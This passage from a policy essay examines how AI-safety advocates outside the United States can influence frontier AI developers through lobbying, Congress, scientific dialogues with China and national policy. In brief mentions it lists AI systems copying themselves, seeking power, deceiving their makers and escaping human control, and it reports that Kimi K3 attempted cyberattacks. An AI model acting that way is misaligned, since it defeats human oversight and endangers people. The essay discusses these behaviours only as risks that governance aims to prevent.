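PauseAI's British branch later put pressure on a developer directly rather than through a government. In August 2025 it published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

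Google had already published a fuller safety report in April, so the letter did not cause its release. The letter might make Google publish sooner next time, because missing a deadline now hurts the company politically. Pressing a company directly does not require persuading Washington, but it works only if the company has already made a promise that outsiders can check.

### Campaigning inside the United States

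ControlAI has also gone to Congress itself. Over about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. The figures allow a rough comparison with Britain:

British meetings: 160 ÷ (3 staff × 16/12 years) = 40 per staff-year

Members of Congress: 18 ÷ (1.2 staff × 9/12 years) = 20 per staff-year

A meeting with a member of Congress therefore took about twice as much staff time as a meeting with a British politician. This comparison leaves out the many meetings with congressional staff, so the difference may be smaller. But a member of Congress can vote on a law that binds OpenAI, while a British MP can only ask the British government to raise the matter with Washington. The American meetings look like a better use of staff time on these figures.

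The clearest result so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 and 24 September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies could not train or modify systems above 10^25 operations until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. They also could not deploy unreleased systems.

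The bill's penalties would include up to 20 years in prison. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office also lists a "corporate death penalty". Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November elections. Trump would almost certainly veto them, so their main effect for now may be to make milder proposals look moderate. Sanders had been worried about AI for some time, and he might have written a similar bill without ControlAI's advice.

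Scientists from abroad can reach Congress without an organisation behind them. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, and the British-born Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Amodei. The senators wanted their expertise, so Bengio did not need the Canadian government to speak for him. Congress has passed no law on frontier training since, but the hearing put warnings of extreme risk into the Senate's record before most voters had heard of them. Few people have Bengio's reputation, so most foreign advocates can use this route only by supplying evidence to someone like him.

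Employees have an even more direct route. In July 2026 employees published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Amodei used almost the same phrase in the title of an essay that committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. The letter may have influenced him, but the similar title is weak evidence of that, and security incidents that summer gave him other reasons to write.

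Researchers have more leverage over an AI developer than foreign ministers do, because the developer needs them to train its next model. Many of those researchers come from smaller countries. A French engineer at Anthropic could therefore influence how it trains its models more than a French diplomat could, provided she is willing to risk her job. If she depends on a work visa, she may have to leave the country soon after losing it.

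### Limits on foreign lobbying and money

Foreigners may legally talk to members of Congress. The main restrictions concern disclosure and election money. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, anyone who does political work in the United States at the request or direction of a "foreign principal" must generally register with the Justice Department. A foreign principal can be a private person or a charity as well as a government.

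One exemption in the US Foreign Agents Registration Act usually lets a lobbyist with a private foreign client register under the ordinary lobbying law, which requires less disclosure. The exemption does not apply if the client is a foreign government or if the work mainly benefits one. A British charity could therefore pay a Washington lobbyist fairly easily. If the British government paid for the same work, the lobbyist would have to disclose far more, and opponents could describe the campaign as foreign state influence.

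Election money is much more restricted. Federal law bans foreign nationals, except permanent US residents, from donating or spending money in federal, state or local elections. The political committee Leading the Future, which opposes strict state AI rules, launched in 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. A Canadian who disagreed with it could not pay for advertisements supporting its opponents, but could pay for research on AI risk that American voters might read.

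The American visa bans on five Europeans in December 2025 concerned online speech, but an AI campaigner who needs a visa to meet senators would also have reason to be careful.

A campaign that obeys every rule can also lose trust because it is foreign. In September 2026, *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push*, an article on the conservative website RedState, repeated a claim that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London". As proof it cited a sentence in TIME, which reported only that ControlAI had consulted on the bill. The article also objected to ControlAI's support from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

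ControlAI might have reduced this risk by having American partners present the proposal and by disclosing its role early. Hiding its role would have been worse, because a reporter could have revealed it later.

### Why public campaigning is largely closed in China

China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations took effect in January 2017. A foreign organisation that wants a permanent presence needs a Chinese official body as its sponsor and must register an office with the police. Otherwise it can work with a Chinese partner on a temporary project, normally for no more than a year. The law also covers organisations from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

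Chinese law bars overseas organisations from taking part in political activities in mainland China or paying for them. It also bars them from raising money there and generally from recruiting members. Police can question their staff, inspect their offices, and detain people for up to 15 days for some violations. ControlAI could not legally repeat its British campaign in Beijing, and a Chinese citizen who organised a PauseAI protest without permission could face punishment.

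Foreign campaigners can still appeal to Beijing, but it may find them easy to dismiss. When Amodei published his essay in September 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Amodei leads an American company and favours strict chip controls on China, so Beijing had more reason than usual to distrust him. Gruffydd-Jones's results suggest that officials could use such criticism to rally the public, and that a similar message from Brazil or the African Union might cause less resentment.

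The overseas NGO law does not cover exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals, and research institutes in science and engineering. Those exchanges follow other rules, so a professor from Toronto can discuss AI safety with a colleague at Tsinghua University much more easily than an activist from Toronto can hand out leaflets in Beijing.

### What unofficial dialogues have produced

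The International Dialogues on AI Safety use this opening. Leading Chinese and Western scientists first met in England in October 2023, and then in Beijing in March 2024. In Beijing they agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- seek power in ways its makers did not approve;
- help someone create weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own;
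- deceive its makers about its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other limits.

At a later meeting in Venice in 2024, the scientists called for agreements between states on preparing for AI emergencies, and for research on how to verify safety claims. In Shanghai in 2025, they asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them. The participants could not commit their governments or any company, but some of the Chinese participants advise officials.

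Some of the same concerns then appeared in Chinese official guidance. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that warned of systems copying themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 gave more attention to loss of control.

The timing is consistent with the dialogues having had an influence, but Chinese researchers had been reading and writing about these dangers for years. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control in October 2023, the month of the first meeting. The dialogues are therefore unlikely to have introduced the general idea to Beijing, though they may have helped Chinese scientists describe specific dangers in terms that officials would accept.

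Unofficial talks may also have contributed to an agreement on nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began such talks on military AI in 2019, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks had given experts on both sides several years to discuss the subject. But both governments already had strong reasons to keep humans in control of those decisions, and officials had their own channels for discussing them.

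Neither example shows a change in how Moonshot trains a model. The 2024 framework was guidance without penalties, and almost two years after it appeared, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. Foreign scientists may have helped shape official language in China, but the government would still have to turn that language into rules for developers.

### Does foreign pressure discredit safety advocates?

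Leicht thinks campaigns to constrain American developers from abroad hurt the cause in three ways. In the United States, advocates have to defend themselves against claims that they want to import European rules. Campaigns that openly aim to constrain the country from outside also make officials there suspicious of every international agreement. Finally, the campaigners' own government may stop listening to them if they seem willing to use its limited influence on a global mission.

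He warned that one or two media campaigns could badly damage the movement's reputation in America. The RedState article is the kind of attack he had in mind, but it came from one partisan website in a year when most Republican voters supported safety rules. His prediction would look much stronger if moderate senators started citing ControlAI's involvement as their reason for opposing a bill, but none is known to have done so.

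Leicht wants advocates in middle powers to help their own countries cope with AI that someone else controls. They could push for better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, help governments plan for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American companies, and reduce the chance that AI's uneven spread sets off a war. He argues that governments would pay for this out of self-interest. He accepts that a few organisations should keep campaigning for global limits on AI, partly so that other organisations can show they disagree.

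Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, takes nearly the opposite view. He says a national law cannot stop someone from developing superintelligence elsewhere, and that international agreements are the only solution. If a system escaped human control, a well-defended hospital in Ottawa would probably not be safe from it. Leicht answers that an agreement Washington will never accept protects the hospital even less.

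The British campaign suggests that the two strategies can sometimes support each other. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, appeals to the national interest by saying that success would include major investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Concern about extreme risks also did not stop the government from paying for local defences. The autumn Budget had already provided £500 million for testing frontier AI and protecting public services when Burnham announced the Manchester Compact and promised a new cyber defence plan.

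Leicht's point about limited staff still applies. A campaign with three people cannot brief MPs on superintelligence and also write a good plan for protecting water companies from hackers. An official who has heard an advocate ask for sanctions on the United States may also not trust that advocate to help with a plan that depends on American cloud providers.

### The choice facing an advocate in a smaller country

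Suppose a Canadian campaigner has two years and a small budget. She could press Ottawa to ask Washington for a limit on training, or she could work with American partners on the same limit in Congress. With invented chances for each step, the comparison might look like this:

Through Ottawa: 40% (Canada asks) × 2% (Washington agrees) × 50% (developers change) = 0.4%

Through Congress: 1% (Congress passes a law) × 50% (developers change) = 0.5%

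The two routes are nearly equal because Ottawa is easy to persuade but has little influence over Washington. Doubling her chance of success in Ottawa to 80% would raise the first result to only 0.8%. She would gain more by choosing a request that Washington is more likely to grant. If she asked for early warning of dangerous test results and the chance of American agreement rose to 20%, the result would be 4%. An early warning would reduce the risk less than a limit on training, but she would be ten times as likely to get it.

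The right choice also depends on who the advocate is. A respected computer scientist could brief senators or attend a dialogue in China, where a professional campaigner would be unwelcome. An engineer could apply for a job at a frontier developer, but she would then help build the models that worry her. A Dutch advocate has more reason than a Canadian one to work through her own government, because Washington wants Dutch cooperation on ASML.

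Someone with none of these advantages will probably do the most good by asking her own government for things it can do without American permission, such as securing hospitals, funding safety research and requiring companies to report incidents. She can add one modest request to Washington, timed for when American officials need something from her country. If she also approaches Congress, American partners should lead the campaign, and she should be open about her part in it.
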